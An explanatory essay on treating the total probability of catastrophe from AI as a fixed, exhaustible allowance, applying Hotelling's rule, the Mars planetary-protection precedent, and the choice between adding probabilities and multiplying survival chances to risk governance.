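# Spending a Fixed Total of Catastrophic AI Risk Over Time: The Economics of an Exhaustible Allowance

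## What a fixed allowance of catastrophic AI risk would be

A fixed allowance of catastrophic AI risk is a ceiling on the total probability, over all time, that artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe. "Catastrophe" here means an event, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, that destroys the value of the whole future and so can happen only once. A society that adopts such a ceiling accepts that building advanced AI carries some danger and decides in advance how much it will tolerate in total. Every risky step, such as training a more capable system or letting it run a power grid, uses up part of that total and leaves less for later generations.

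A fixed ceiling on total catastrophic AI risk makes that risk similar to an exhaustible resource. Economists have a well-developed theory of such resources, which they built mainly for mines and oil fields. The question becomes how much of the total a society should use this year and how much it should leave for later. Most AI safety debate is about whether a particular system is safe enough to release. An allowance connects these decisions, because the risk taken on one system leaves less for the next.

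### Keeping the account

A society spends its allowance at the hazard rate, h, which is the chance of catastrophe per year that it accepts at a given time, given that it has survived so far. The hazard rate added up over the years gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the chance of having survived is e^(−H), where e is about 2.718. An allowance of size R is the rule that H may never exceed R. With R = 0.10, a society that spends its whole allowance has a survival chance of e^(−0.10), or 90.5 per cent, which leaves a 9.5 per cent chance of catastrophe. For totals this small, the allowance and the probability of catastrophe are nearly equal. Critics dispute whether risks at different times should be added up.

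The following ledger, with figures invented for illustration, shows five years of spending from an allowance of 0.10.

| Year | Risk spent that year (h) | Spent so far (H) | Left | Chance of surviving to year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 99.0% |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.025 | 0.075 | 97.5% |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.055 | 95.6% |
| 4 | 0.020 | 0.065 | 0.035 | 93.7% |
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.075 | 0.025 | 92.8% |

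The society has used three quarters of its allowance. At the year 5 rate, the rest would last two and a half years, after which the society could never take any risk with AI again.

Some of this spending is transition risk, which comes from developing or deploying something new. If a is the amount of progress in a year and k is the risk taken per unit of progress, then h = k × a, and a year without progress adds no transition risk. State risk comes from being at a certain level of technology and lasts as long as the world stays there. Once powerful systems exist that a hostile group could use for mass murder, the hazard continues even if all development stops. A state risk of 0.002 a year would use up the 0.025 left in the ledger in twelve and a half years, even without any progress.

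A finite allowance therefore cannot cover a constant state risk forever. To stay within its total, a society must at some point start reducing state risk towards zero, fast enough that the sum over all later years is finite. This may require new technology, which adds transition risk.

### How far the comparison with a mine holds

A resource is exhaustible if its stock is fixed, using it is final, and people gain something by using it. How well does a risk allowance meet these conditions?

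Use of the allowance is final by construction, because a year's hazard still counts against the total after the year has passed safely. The gain from using it is indirect. People accept the risk because it comes with AI progress, which may bring cures, cheaper goods and new knowledge. In this respect the allowance resembles ore, which people want for the metal it yields. The factor k is the amount of risk used per unit of progress, and better safety methods lower k, so the same allowance permits more progress.

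The comparison with oil is weakest in treating the stock as fixed. Geology determines how much oil a field holds, but people choose R and can change it. Pumping has to stop when a field runs dry, whereas the next training run is as feasible as the last when a risk allowance runs out, and only a rule prevents it. The allowance is therefore scarce only to the extent that people keep to R, and developers who expect a future government to raise R have little reason to save any of the allowance.

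The allowance also differs from oil in that leaving some of it unused improves the chance of survival, whereas oil left in the ground forever benefits nobody. R is therefore an upper limit, and a careful society might leave part of it unused. This invites the objection that a society that correctly weighed the harm of each risky step would not need a limit. Finally, an oil company can measure the barrels it pumps, but a society can only estimate the hazard rate of an event that has never happened.

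### Permits to endanger the world

An informal online proposal from 2016 turned the idea into a scheme of property rights called "risk contracts", modeled on the market in carbon permits. Anyone who acquired enough permits could run an experiment that might destroy the world, and the number of permits in existence would cap total global risk. The initial permits would go to individual people, for example a probability of 10^−15 to each human then alive. With some 7.4 billion people, that comes to a total of about seven in a million, less than one ten-thousandth of an allowance of 0.10.

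A buyer of risk permits who breaks the rules can do unlimited damage, so these permits need a feature that carbon permits lack. Under the proposal, the seller would have to deduct the buyer's chance of breaking the contract from the amount transferred. A seller whose holding was too small to cover that chance could not sell to that buyer.

AI systems would also hold budgets, and would pass part of them on to any successors they built. Suppose that each system gives its successor half of its own budget, and that one unit of safety work halves the chance that the successor goes wrong. The successors' budgets are then a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on of the original, and their sum never exceeds the original, however long the chain becomes. Each generation needs one more unit of safety work than the one before it, so the total work grows roughly with the square of the number of generations,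 from 55 units for ten generations to 5,050 for a hundred.

An obvious difficulty with the scheme is that nothing measures the probability that the world ends in the way that a meter on a chimney measures carbon dioxide. Its defender replied that upper bounds would be enough, as they are for rocket designers who calculate how many backup components a critical system needs. That reply works for failures that engineers understand, but it is much weaker for AI, where the danger may come from something left out of the model used to calculate the bound. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management had calculated that its risk was low before it collapsed in 1998.

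### The Mars precedent

Space scientists ran something much closer to a working allowance from the 1960s until 1984. They feared that microbes aboard a spacecraft might take hold on Mars and permanently spoil the search for native life. The astronomer Carl Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman wanted to limit the total risk. According to *A Critique of Current Spacecraft Sterilization Standards*, a record of comments made to a NASA subcommittee in December 1965, they sought a 0.999 chance that Mars would stay uncontaminated until landers had completed about 1,200 experiments. They split the remaining 0.001 chance of contamination equally between landers and craft that would fly past or orbit the planet.

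The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, made one in a thousand its policy. Hall's *Planetary Quarantine*, an account from within NASA, dates this decision to 1964. The National Academies' *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection* and Tennen's *Evolution of the Planetary Protection Policy* (2002) both date it to 1969, and the National Academies report dates only the limits for single spacecraft to 1964. The total applied to a "period of biological exploration" that COSPAR expected to end in 1988. A planner in 1970 therefore knew roughly how long the allowance had to last, which nobody planning an allowance for AI would know.

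Nations received fractions of the total and, as Tennen describes, divided them among their own missions. Barengoltz, Bergstrom and colleagues (1981), in *A Proposed New Policy for Planetary Protection*, put the American share at 0.44 in a thousand for each planet of interest. A NASA official allotted part of it to each mission, based on the mission's type and the number of flights still to come. Hall lists an allotment of one in ten thousand for each of the two Viking launches to Mars. On those figures, the two launches together took up nearly half of the American share for the planet.

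Each project then had to show that it would stay within its portion. Engineers multiplied the number of microbes aboard at launch by the chances that a microbe would survive the vacuum and ultraviolet light of space, survive entry into the atmosphere, escape from the spacecraft and grow. If the product was too high, they could sterilise the craft more thoroughly, usually with dry heat. Like lowering k, this allowed more exploration for the same amount of risk. Officials also considered cost when they divided the total. Hall explains that they favoured flybys and orbiters over landers because reliable guidance was often enough to keep those craft within their limits without expensive decontamination.

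The weak point was that the inputs were uncertain. Dividing a total among missions requires a forecast of how many missions there will be, and that forecast could be badly wrong. *A Critique of Current Spacecraft Sterilization Standards* worked backwards from COSPAR's limit for a single lander and found that it made sense only if about 555 landers were to leave for Mars in roughly a decade. With a more plausible 30, each lander's limit could have been more than fifteen times looser. It was also unclear how much of the total had already been used. *Planetary Contamination II*, an analysis of Soviet and American practice, raised the question of how many microbes had already reached Mars and Venus, and how many more would arrive on Soviet flights whatever the United States did.

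The probability that a microbe would grow on Mars caused still more trouble. According to the National Academies, published estimates of it varied by as much as ten orders of magnitude between 1964 and 1978, and it dominated the result. A committee of the Space Science Board, which advised NASA, called it "inappropriate" to put numerical probabilities on "phenomena that are qualitatively unknown". The Board nevertheless supplied a figure for the outer planets, below 10^−14. Barengoltz and colleagues say openly that the figure was meant to let every mission to those planets pass, because NASA had committed itself to demonstrating compliance mathematically. By then the calculation required active removal of microbes only for missions to Mars and possibly Venus. Missions elsewhere needed clean-room assembly at most. In 1984 COSPAR stopped basing its policy mainly on the overall total and sorted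 missions into categories by target and type, with cleaning and paperwork requirements that depended on the category.

The Mars case shows that governments can agree on a cumulative probability, divide it and administer it for years. It is less encouraging about measurement, because the AI counterpart of the growth estimate is the chance that a system of a given capability causes a catastrophe, which is at least as hard to estimate. The stakes are also much higher for AI. The worst outcome on Mars was the loss of a scientific opportunity, and even for that COSPAR allowed only a hundredth of the 0.10 in the ledger above.

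### Limits on AI risk in current practice

Most proposals for limiting AI risk have taken a form other than a fixed allowance. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), which concerns the most capable general-purpose systems, defines a risk threshold as a limit on the acceptable level of estimated risk, where risk combines the likelihood and severity of harm. Its precedents come from industries that limit rates. American aviation rules allow at most one failure that prevents safe flight and landing per billion flight-hours, and the British nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable if it exceeds one in ten thousand per plant-year. The paper's AI example limits how much a single system may raise the likelihood of a costly cyberattack.

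Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, likewise prefer to state risk tolerance as probability and severity per unit of time. One example is a chance of no more than 10 per cent per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They would turn such a tolerance into paired tests of capability and safeguards. Once a system reaches a given level of capability, its safeguards must reach a matching level or development stops. In the notation above, this roughly means capping h and requiring k to fall as capability grows.

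A yearly cap on risk suits harms the world recovers from. Airlines go on flying after a crash, and the public cares how often crashes happen. For a catastrophe that can happen only once, a yearly cap lets the total risk keep growing. Running at a limit of 2 per cent a year would use up an allowance of 0.10 in five years. After fifty years, the cumulative hazard would reach 1.0 and the chance of catastrophe 63 per cent, even though the world never broke the rule. A limit per system doesn't cap the total either, because it doesn't restrict the number of systems. A hundred systems that each carry a risk of one in a thousand together use up the whole 0.10.

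Both groups of researchers think that regulators rather than companies should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable, which suggests that regulators would choose R. Koessler and colleagues add that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to settle decisions alone. They advise companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, which concern what a system can do and are easier to test, and then to rely mainly on the capability thresholds. COSPAR made a similar move in 1984, from a probability that nobody could estimate to categories that officials could apply.

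In February 2025 Campos and colleagues wrote that no AI developer had explicitly set a risk tolerance of the kind they describe. Companies' risk reports on their own models tend to rate catastrophic dangers in words such as "low" or "very low", but tracking how much of an allowance remains requires numbers. As of December 2026, no AI company or government has publicly adopted a cumulative risk total.

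## Why the price of risk rises as the allowance is used up

In a 1931 article, "The Economics of Exhaustible Resources", the economist Harold Hotelling worked out how fast to use up a mine. His result, known as Hotelling's rule, is that under the best plan the value of one more unit of the resource, minus the cost of extracting it, rises every year at the discount rate. If the resource is permitted risk from AI, a risky project has to deliver more benefit per unit of risk the later it comes. The AI figures below illustrate the reasoning and are not estimates of the real dangers or benefits.

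### Two decades

Suppose that only the next two decades matter. The society may take a total risk of 10 per cent (R = 0.10), and it discounts later benefits at ρ = 3 per cent a year, a rate chosen only for illustration. A benefit that arrives ten years later therefore counts for e^(−0.3), or 74 per cent, of the same benefit now. Risk per unit of progress stays the same, so doubling the risk doubles the progress. Benefits are logarithmic, so doubling the progress made in a decade always adds the same amount of benefit. In a decade with risk h, an extra unit of risk therefore adds 1/h to the benefit.

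If each decade has 5 per cent, an extra unit of risk adds 1/0.05 = 20 in either one, but the second decade's 20 is worth only 14.8 today. Moving a little risk into the first decade therefore gains more than it loses. Each further unit moved adds less to the first decade and takes more from the second, until the gain and loss are equal at about 5.7 per cent in the first decade and 4.3 per cent in the second. An extra unit of risk then adds 17.4 in the first decade and 23.5 in the second, which is also 17.4 when discounted by ten years.

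From there, any shift makes the society worse off. Moving one percentage point of risk from the first decade to the second loses 0.191 of benefit and gains 0.156 after discounting. Moving a point the other way gains 0.160 and loses 0.198. QuantEcon's *Optimal Savings I*, a lecture on how fast to eat a cake that will never be replaced, uses the same test. It moves a little from one period to the next and checks that the total value does not change.

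### A price for every year

The test applies to any two moments, however close together. Let B(h) be the yearly benefit of the progress that a hazard rate of h makes possible, and B′(h) be the marginal benefit, the extra benefit per extra unit of risk. The society wants to maximise the sum of e^(−ρt) × B(h(t)) over all future years while keeping the sum of h(t) within R. This objective ignores the possibility that a catastrophe cuts the benefits short.

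If moving a sliver of risk between two dates gains nothing, the discounted marginal benefit must be the same at both. This has to hold for every pair of dates, so e^(−ρt) × B′(h(t)) equals one constant, λ, throughout. Rearranged, this is Hotelling's rule:

B′(h(t)) = λe^(ρt)

The marginal benefit of risk rises at the rate ρ. At each date it equals the scarcity rent, which is the value of having one more unit of allowance at that date. The rent at the start is λ. Livernois (2009), in *On the Empirical Significance of the Hotelling Rule*, lists other names for the rent, including shadow price, royalty and marginal user cost.

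Gaudet (2007) treats an unused stock as an asset that must earn a return to be worth holding. Ore in the ground pays no interest, so its owner gains from keeping it only if its value grows. Unspent allowance also yields no return unless its value grows. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, saving a unit for twenty years makes sense only if it will then do at least 1.8 times as much good as it would now.

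The rule sets how fast the price rises, but the starting price depends on the size of the allowance. If the price starts too low, the society takes too much risk early and uses up the allowance too soon. If it starts too high, part of the allowance that could have done some good is never used. *Resource Extraction*, a textbook example, finds the starting amount by setting total use over all periods equal to the stock.

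An exact path requires a particular benefit curve. The usual choice has constant curvature σ, which means that raising a year's risk spending by 1 per cent lowers the marginal benefit by about σ per cent. The logarithmic case is σ = 1. With B′(h) = h^(−σ), the rule makes spending fall at the rate ρ/σ. Spending that starts at h(0) and falls at that rate forever adds up to h(0) × σ/ρ. Setting this equal to R gives

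h(0) = ρR/σ

With ρ = 3 per cent, R = 0.10 and σ = 1, the society takes a 0.3 per cent risk in the first year, and its risk-taking then falls by 3 per cent a year. After 23 years, it has used half of the allowance and the price of risk has doubled.

| Year | Risk per year (σ = 1) | Allowance left (σ = 1) | Price of risk (start = 1) | Allowance left if σ = 0.5 | Allowance left if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
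| 0 | 0.30% | 10.0% | 1.00 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 0.22% | 7.4% | 1.35 | 5.5% | 8.6% |
| 25 | 0.14% | 4.7% | 2.12 | 2.2% | 6.9% |
| 50 | 0.07% | 2.2% | 4.48 | 0.5% | 4.7% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 20.09 | 0.02% | 2.2% |

The first decade now gets 2.6 per cent of risk and the second 1.9 per cent. These amounts are smaller than in the two-decade example because later decades also get a share, but the ratio between them is the same.

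Higher curvature makes the society spread its risk more evenly, because concentrating progress in one year then yields little. The price grows at 3 per cent a year in every column, since curvature affects only how far yearly risk use must fall to match that growth. In QuantEcon's solution, the best plan uses the same share of the remaining allowance each year, about 3 per cent in the base case. Officials who inherit the allowance in year 40 can therefore apply the same formula to what is left and arrive at their predecessors' plan.

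The method needs some discounting. Without it, the formula gives a starting rate of zero, and Mitra and Sorger (2015) note that no best plan exists. With diminishing returns, any plan could be improved by spreading the allowance more thinly over a longer period.

### How the spending ends

In the base case, the allowance never runs out completely. With constant curvature, the marginal benefit of progress grows without limit as a year's progress approaches zero, so some small step is always worth taking, however high the price of risk. This assumption is convenient but hard to believe about AI. A year without any new AI capability might be a serious loss, but the marginal benefit of the first small advance that year would surely be finite.

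A more plausible benefit curve has a ceiling. The price of oil cannot stay above the cost of a plentiful substitute, which resource economists call a backstop technology. For advanced AI, the substitute could be ordinary human research or narrow AI systems too weak to be dangerous. If people can get a cure another way at a known cost, they will accept only a limited amount of risk to get it from advanced AI.

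If the marginal benefit of risk has a ceiling, the allowance runs out on a definite date. Suppose that the first unit of risk in any year brings a benefit of b, and that the marginal benefit falls in a straight line to zero at a risk of 1 per cent a year, beyond which faster progress is useless. The price rises at 3 per cent a year and must reach b just as the allowance runs out. If the price reached b sooner, the remaining allowance would go unused, because no risk would be worth taking at a higher price. If the allowance ran out before the price reached b, the society could have gained by saving a little more of it for later. With R = 0.10, the price reaches b at the right moment if it starts at 41 per cent of b. Risk-taking then begins at 0.59 per cent a year and falls to zero after just under 30 years.

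At that date, the society would still gain b from one more unit of risk. It has none left because using each unit earlier was worth more after discounting. A government would therefore be most tempted to raise R just when the plan requires it to stop taking risk.

If benefits are linear, meaning that every unit of progress is worth the same however fast it comes, the society should use the whole allowance immediately. Waiting cannot raise the marginal benefit, and discounting makes later benefits worth less. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, find that in fields from animal behaviour to machine learning, the best plan uses everything at a single date when rewards are proportional to the amount used, while diminishing returns make it worthwhile to spread use over time. If benefits were linear but engineers could not take risk that fast, the society should work at full speed until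 the allowance ran out and then stop for good.

The shape of the benefit curve therefore matters as much as the discount rate. Diminishing returns within a year are plausible if hospitals, firms and governments need time to adopt each new capability, or if developers do the most useful projects first. If AI systems remove those bottlenecks, the benefit curve may be nearly straight, which would make the case for spending the allowance early much stronger.

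### The bar a project has to clear

A project is worth its risk only if its benefit per unit of risk, after subtracting ordinary costs such as chips and salaries, exceeds the current scarcity rent.

Suppose that the price of risk today is $100 billion per unit, where a unit is a one-in-ten-thousand chance of catastrophe, and that a dollar is worth the same to people in every year. A new model with a benefit of $300 billion and a risk of two units passes because it brings $150 billion per unit. A smaller project with a benefit of $40 billion and a risk of half a unit is four times safer but fails because it brings only $80 billion per unit. The price reaches $150 billion after about thirteen and a half years, and from then on the first project would fail too.

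The price of risk rises at the discount rate, so the allowance a project uses has the same cost in today's terms whenever the project happens. The project's benefit, however, is worth less in today's terms with every year of delay. A project that passes the test should therefore go ahead at once, and one that fails today will fail by a wider margin next year. Waiting helps only if the project changes in the meantime, for example if researchers find a safer way to do it.

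A common price would also let people who never meet make consistent decisions. *Risk contracts*, the 2016 scheme for tradeable permits, described the permits as an "internal currency" for decisions by many independent agents. A laboratory in one country and a power company in another could each compare its own project with the price without knowing the other's plans, though both would still have to estimate their risks honestly.

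Recent proposals to slow AI development contain no such price. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests a cap on existential risk of, for example, 1 per cent per company per month. Three companies at that limit would use up an allowance of 0.10 in a little over three months. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) builds an economic model of such a cap, using the definitions of hazard and cumulative hazard given above. It reports how much AI service customers lose and how likely a catastrophe remains, but does not convert one into the other. Under a cap alone, a company pays nothing for risk below the limit and so has little reason to reduce it further, whereas a price on every unit of risk would let the company save money by removing even a small danger.

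Gan's scenario also casts doubt on the base case's assumption that risk per unit of progress is constant. The scenario is based on the AI Futures Project's judgments and covers an 18-month race from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. It places three quarters of the danger in the last three months. If later steps are that much more dangerous, progress has to slow much faster than risk-taking does. The price of the allowance would still rise at the discount rate, but each later step would use more of the allowance.

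### The record in mineral markets

For mines, Hotelling's rule is also a prediction about prices. An owner can sell ore today and invest the money, or leave the ore in the ground. If the price of ore, net of extraction costs, rose more slowly than the interest rate, owners would sell now, and if it rose faster, they would wait. In a competitive market, the net price should therefore rise at the interest rate. Hotelling was answering conservationists who believed private owners would use up minerals too quickly. As Livernois explains, he argued that a competitive market would deplete them at the socially best rate, provided the interest rate matched society's discount rate and nothing else distorted the market.

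Prices of exhaustible resources have mostly not followed this pattern. Schmidt (1988), in *Hotelling's Rule Repealed?*, found that the prices of important exhaustible resources had not risen in real terms over the previous century. Capliez, Grekou and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Mineral Commodity Prices?*, studied up to 65 minerals using data from as far back as 1900. They found that changes in demand explained most of the price movements, and they found little support for the idea that growing scarcity had driven them.

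Market prices are only indirect evidence about Hotelling's rule, because the rule concerns the scarcity rent, and falling extraction costs can hide a rising rent. Lin and Wagner (2007) use this point to reconcile trendless prices with Hotelling's theory. Using data from 1970 to 2004, they could not reject the hypothesis that better technology exactly offset the rising cost of working poorer deposits.

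Direct tests of the rule have gone little better. In the studies that Livernois reviews, one estimate put the scarcity rent of Canadian nickel at no more than 5 per cent of the metal's value. Monthly records from an underground mine implied a negative interest rate, which contradicts the rule. In its simplest form, the rule also implies that an oil reserve should sell for the current net price times the number of barrels, but many have sold for about half that. The best result comes from auctions of old-growth timber in the American Pacific Northwest, where bids implied a plausible interest rate of 8.6 per cent. Livernois warns that prices were so volatile that even this test would have had difficulty rejecting the rule if it were false. He concludes that scarcity may have been the least important influence on mineral prices so far.

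### Why a planner can still use the rule

Much of this failure comes from features of mineral markets that a risk allowance lacks. Nobody knows how much of a mineral there is, and estimates keep growing. In 1987, according to Livernois, the US Geological Survey saw at most a 5 per cent chance that as much as 222 billion barrels of oil remained to be discovered and developed. Between 1988 and the time Livernois wrote, the world pumped 478 billion barrels, and it still had proved reserves of more than 1,000 billion. In *Are we running out of exhaustible resources?*, Pretis, Hepburn and colleagues examined 48 commodities from 1957 to 2015 and concluded that the world is unlikely to exhaust the economically valuable ones soon. A limit that nobody expects to reach has little effect on prices. A society that enforced an allowance of 0.10 would face a known limit that exploration could not raise.

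Markets also depend on how owners behave. Some mineral producers have the power to set prices, and Livernois cites the view that mining firms ignore scarcity rent when they decide how much to produce. A planner who wants to make the best use of an allowance can still use Hotelling's condition to identify plans that could be improved, however nickel producers behave.

The rule's history fits this reading. In *The Hotelling Rule in Non-Renewable Resource Economics*, Ferreira da Cunha and Missemer (2020) used Hotelling's unpublished papers to reassess the rule's place in the field. According to *A century of misunderstanding of a key tool in the economics of natural resources*, a summary by the French national research centre (CNRS), Hotelling had devised the rule by 1924 for abstract assets and never intended it for actual mines. An allowance fixed by decree is much more like an abstract asset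 than a copper deposit is.

Livernois suggests that the timber result occurred because the auctions revealed the scarcity rent directly and because expectations about the remaining stock probably changed little. A government could reproduce both conditions by auctioning risk permits from a total that it kept fixed.

In the base case, doubling the total allowance, R, immediately halves the price of risk, just as a huge oil discovery would lower the rent on every existing well. Livernois simulated a mineral price that obeyed Hotelling's rule over 100 periods, but with falling costs, small random shocks and four unexpected increases in reserves. The rule was hardly recognisable from the first fifty or sixty periods alone. If a government raised its allowance four times in a century, the rule could be just as hard to recognise in the price of risk.

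## Adding probabilities or multiplying chances of survival

A government with a risk allowance would probably start by adding up the probability of catastrophe from each risky step. This works well for small totals. Ten yearly risks of 1 per cent add up to 10 per cent. A society with a 99 per cent chance of surviving each year has a 0.99^10, or 90.4 per cent, chance of surviving all ten, so the true chance of catastrophe over the decade is 9.6 per cent. The sum is slightly too high because it counts a catastrophe in year 8 even in cases where the world ended in year 3.

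Adding the probabilities stops making sense when the total is large. If someone plays Russian roulette seven times, spinning the six-chambered revolver before each pull, the chances of death add up to 7/6, or 117 per cent. The chance of surviving all seven pulls is (5/6)^7, or about 28 per cent, so the actual chance of death is about 72 per cent.

### The dispute over the revolver

The example of seven pulls comes from an online critic of *Risk contracts*, the scheme for tradeable permits to endanger the world. Under the scheme, permit holders would deduct each action's probability of destroying the world from their budget by "simple subtraction", unless the actions were very highly correlated. The critic objected that subtraction treats every later risk as if it were the first, and that people should multiply their chances of survival instead. Under subtraction, a player with a budget of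 1 could pull the trigger only six times, although the seventh pull is no more dangerous than the first.

The critic added that the total depends on how the player describes the game. Seven pulls use up 7/6 of a budget if they are counted as separate events, but 72 per cent if they are counted as one. The scheme's author knew this and replied that the effect was negligible for small probabilities.

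That reply is right for the scheme itself, whose permits totalled about seven in a million. In general, though, the total must be small, not just the individual steps. Cook (2024), in *Small probabilities add, big ones don't*, points out that the approximation needs few events as well as small probabilities. A hundred 1 per cent risks add up to 100 per cent but give a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe. When the steps are small, the error is roughly half the square of the total, or half a percentage point for a total of 10 per cent.

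The problem of description would matter in practice because developers would have a reason to exploit it. Two deployments that each carry a 20 per cent risk use up 40 points if a company registers them separately, but 36 if it registers them as one project. The company would therefore group its deployments into the largest projects it could, without making any of them safer.

### Converting probability into hazard

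Logarithms remove the problem. A step with probability p of causing a catastrophe, given survival up to that step, should use up −ln(1 − p) of the allowance. One pull of the trigger then uses 0.182 and seven use 1.276. A single event with a 72 per cent chance of death also uses 1.276, so bundling the risks doesn't save any of the allowance. Because p is the chance given survival so far, the method also works for steps whose dangers are correlated.

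These charges are amounts of cumulative hazard, H. A society that wants to cap the total probability of catastrophe at P can therefore cap H at −ln(1 − P).

| Cap on total probability (P) | Equivalent cap on cumulative hazard | Chance of catastrophe if H is capped at P instead |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 0.105 | 9.5% |
| 25% | 0.288 | 22.1% |
| 50% | 0.693 | 39.3% |
| 90% | 2.303 | 59.3% |

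Hazard adds exactly, so the reasoning behind Hotelling's rule needs no correction. A society that wants to limit the total probability of catastrophe to exactly 10 per cent sets R at 0.105 instead of 0.10. In the base case, with logarithmic benefits and a 3 per cent discount rate, this raises the first year's risk from 0.300 to 0.316 per cent.

### How engineers divide a failure probability

Engineers who plan routes for autonomous vehicles already divide a total probability among many steps. In chance-constrained planning, the operator sets a maximum probability of mission failure, and software searches for the best plan within that limit. In *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014) give the example of a small aircraft that must fly a passenger from Provincetown to Bedford, Massachusetts, within 30 minutes. The passenger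 accepts at most a 0.001 per cent chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone.

The exact probability of failure over a whole flight is too hard to compute, so the planner uses Boole's inequality, under which the chance of at least one failure is never greater than the sum of the chances of each. If each step has its own ceiling on risk, and these ceilings add up to no more than the mission's, the mission is safe enough, even if the failures are correlated. Adding the probabilities is therefore cautious, and its only drawback is that the vehicle takes slightly less risk than the operator allowed.

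Earlier planners gave every step the same share of the risk. Ono, Williams and Blackmore compare the problem to dividing up a limited resource, and they use the example of a racing driver to explain why equal shares are wasteful. The driver must keep the chance of hitting a wall below 0.1 per cent. Driving close to the wall saves time at a corner but none on a straight, so a good driver keeps a wide margin on the straights and takes the risk at the corner.

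Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014), in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, find the best way to divide the allowed risk by penalizing failure. Their algorithm adds a penalty to a plan's objective function for each step at which the vehicle enters forbidden territory. It finds the best plan at that penalty and adds up the plan's risk. It then raises the penalty if the total is above the ceiling, or lowers it if the total is below, and repeats the search, usually for 10 to 30 rounds. The penalty is a scarcity rent. It stays constant throughout the mission because the algorithm does not discount later steps, just as the rent in Hotelling's rule stays constant when the discount rate is zero.

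Some limits on the risk of failure in space exploration are close to the allowance of 0.10. Before the rover Spirit entered the Martian atmosphere, its operators decided whether to correct its course by checking whether the chance of a safe landing was above 91 per cent. The threshold for its twin, Opportunity, was 96 per cent. With a 9 per cent limit on risk, adding the probabilities of failure instead of multiplying the chances of survival leaves at most about 0.4 percentage points of the permitted risk unused if failures are independent. Control engineers still accept this loss for simplicity, and *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses Boole's inequality in the same way.

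### A price with two parts

Planning software of this kind scores every step, including those that follow a failure. That does little harm if an aircraft briefly enters a no-fly zone and flies on. It matters more in the simple version of Hotelling's rule, which counts the benefits of AI progress in year 50 in full, although a society that takes risks may not survive to enjoy them.

The following derivation extends Hotelling's rule to include survival. It is an illustration, not a published result. Let u be the wellbeing people would have in a year without new AI progress, and let everything after a catastrophe count as zero. The society now maximises the sum over all future years of

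e^(−ρt) × e^(−H(t)) × [u + B(h(t))]

where e^(−H(t)) is the chance of still being alive in year t.

Suppose that the society has reached year t and considers one more sliver of risk. Per unit of risk, it gains the marginal benefit B′(h). It also loses v, the value of survival, because the risk is a chance of losing the entire future. The net gain is B′(h) − v. To compare this with gains at other dates, the society has to discount it and multiply it by the chance of reaching year t. As in the simple rule, the result must equal the same constant λ at every date when the society takes risks. Rearranged, this gives

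B′(h(t)) = v(t) + λe^(ρt + H(t))

The price of risk therefore has two parts: the value of survival, which accounts for the danger itself, and the scarcity rent, which accounts for the allowance used. The rent now rises at ρ + h instead of ρ, because an allowance saved for later is useful only if society survives to spend it. Physical wear has a similar effect on capital, since depreciation acts as discounting, as Tannira and Bettencourt note. With an allowance of 0.10, the extra growth can raise the rent by at most 10.5 per cent in total.

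The value of survival, v, has a larger effect. A year of wellbeing at today's standard counts as 1. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, an endless future at that standard is worth about 33 years, and for simplicity v stays at 33 throughout. Benefits are still logarithmic, and raising a year's progress by 1 per cent is worth a thousandth of a year's wellbeing. The best plan is as follows, with values in years of wellbeing per unit of cumulative hazard.

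| Year | Value of survival (v) | Scarcity rent | Price of risk | Risk taken per year | Allowance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 18 | 52 | 0.19% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 33 | 25 | 58 | 0.17% | 8.2% |
| 25 | 33 | 40 | 74 | 0.14% | 5.9% |
| 50 | 33 | 88 | 121 | 0.08% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 33 | 404 | 437 | 0.02% | 0.8% |

At the start, a 0.1 per cent risk is equivalent to losing about 19 days of everyone's wellbeing, 12 for the danger and 7 for the allowance it uses up. The allowance part (the rent) exceeds the danger part (the value of survival) after about 19 years.

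The society now starts with a risk of 0.19 per cent a year, compared with 0.30 per cent when the calculation ignored survival. It uses half of the allowance in 32 years instead of 23. It spreads the risk more evenly over time because only the rent rises, so the full price grows more slowly than the discount rate in the early decades.

Front-loading risk has a disadvantage because people live longer if a catastrophe comes later. If a society moves a 1 per cent risk of extinction from year 0 to year 10, everyone gains ten years of life in the 1 per cent of cases where the catastrophe happens. That is an expected gain of a tenth of a life-year per person, or about 800 million life-years for a population of eight billion.

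The gain is modest, and the delay also postpones whatever progress the risk would have made possible. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a paper on when to launch AI far more capable than people, Bostrom (2026) stresses that 170,000 people die every day. Over ten years, that comes to about 620 million deaths. If the progress would have given even a fifth of those people ten more years of life, the delay would lose more life-years than it saved.

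### When the limit makes no difference

The scarcity rent is positive only if the limit forces the society to take less risk than it otherwise would. Without a limit, a planner would accept risk until its marginal benefit fell to v. The critic of *Risk contracts* recommended this rule for everyday decisions, such as driving to a cinema if the pleasure outweighs the danger. If the total risk taken under this rule stays below R, raising R would change nothing, so λ is zero. Risk still counts against each project, which must bring more benefit than v.

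Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, studies a planner who weighs economic growth from AI against the risk of extinction. A similarly titled online summary and extension of the model, *The AI Dilemma*, gives an example in which AI raises growth to 30 per cent a year at an extinction risk of 1 per cent a year. The society should keep the AI running until a year of life is worth 30 times a year's consumption. If growing wealth brings it to that point after seven years, the society chooses to stop after using 0.07, so an allowance of 0.10 has no effect. If it would take twenty years, the allowance runs out after ten, and the rent is positive from the start.

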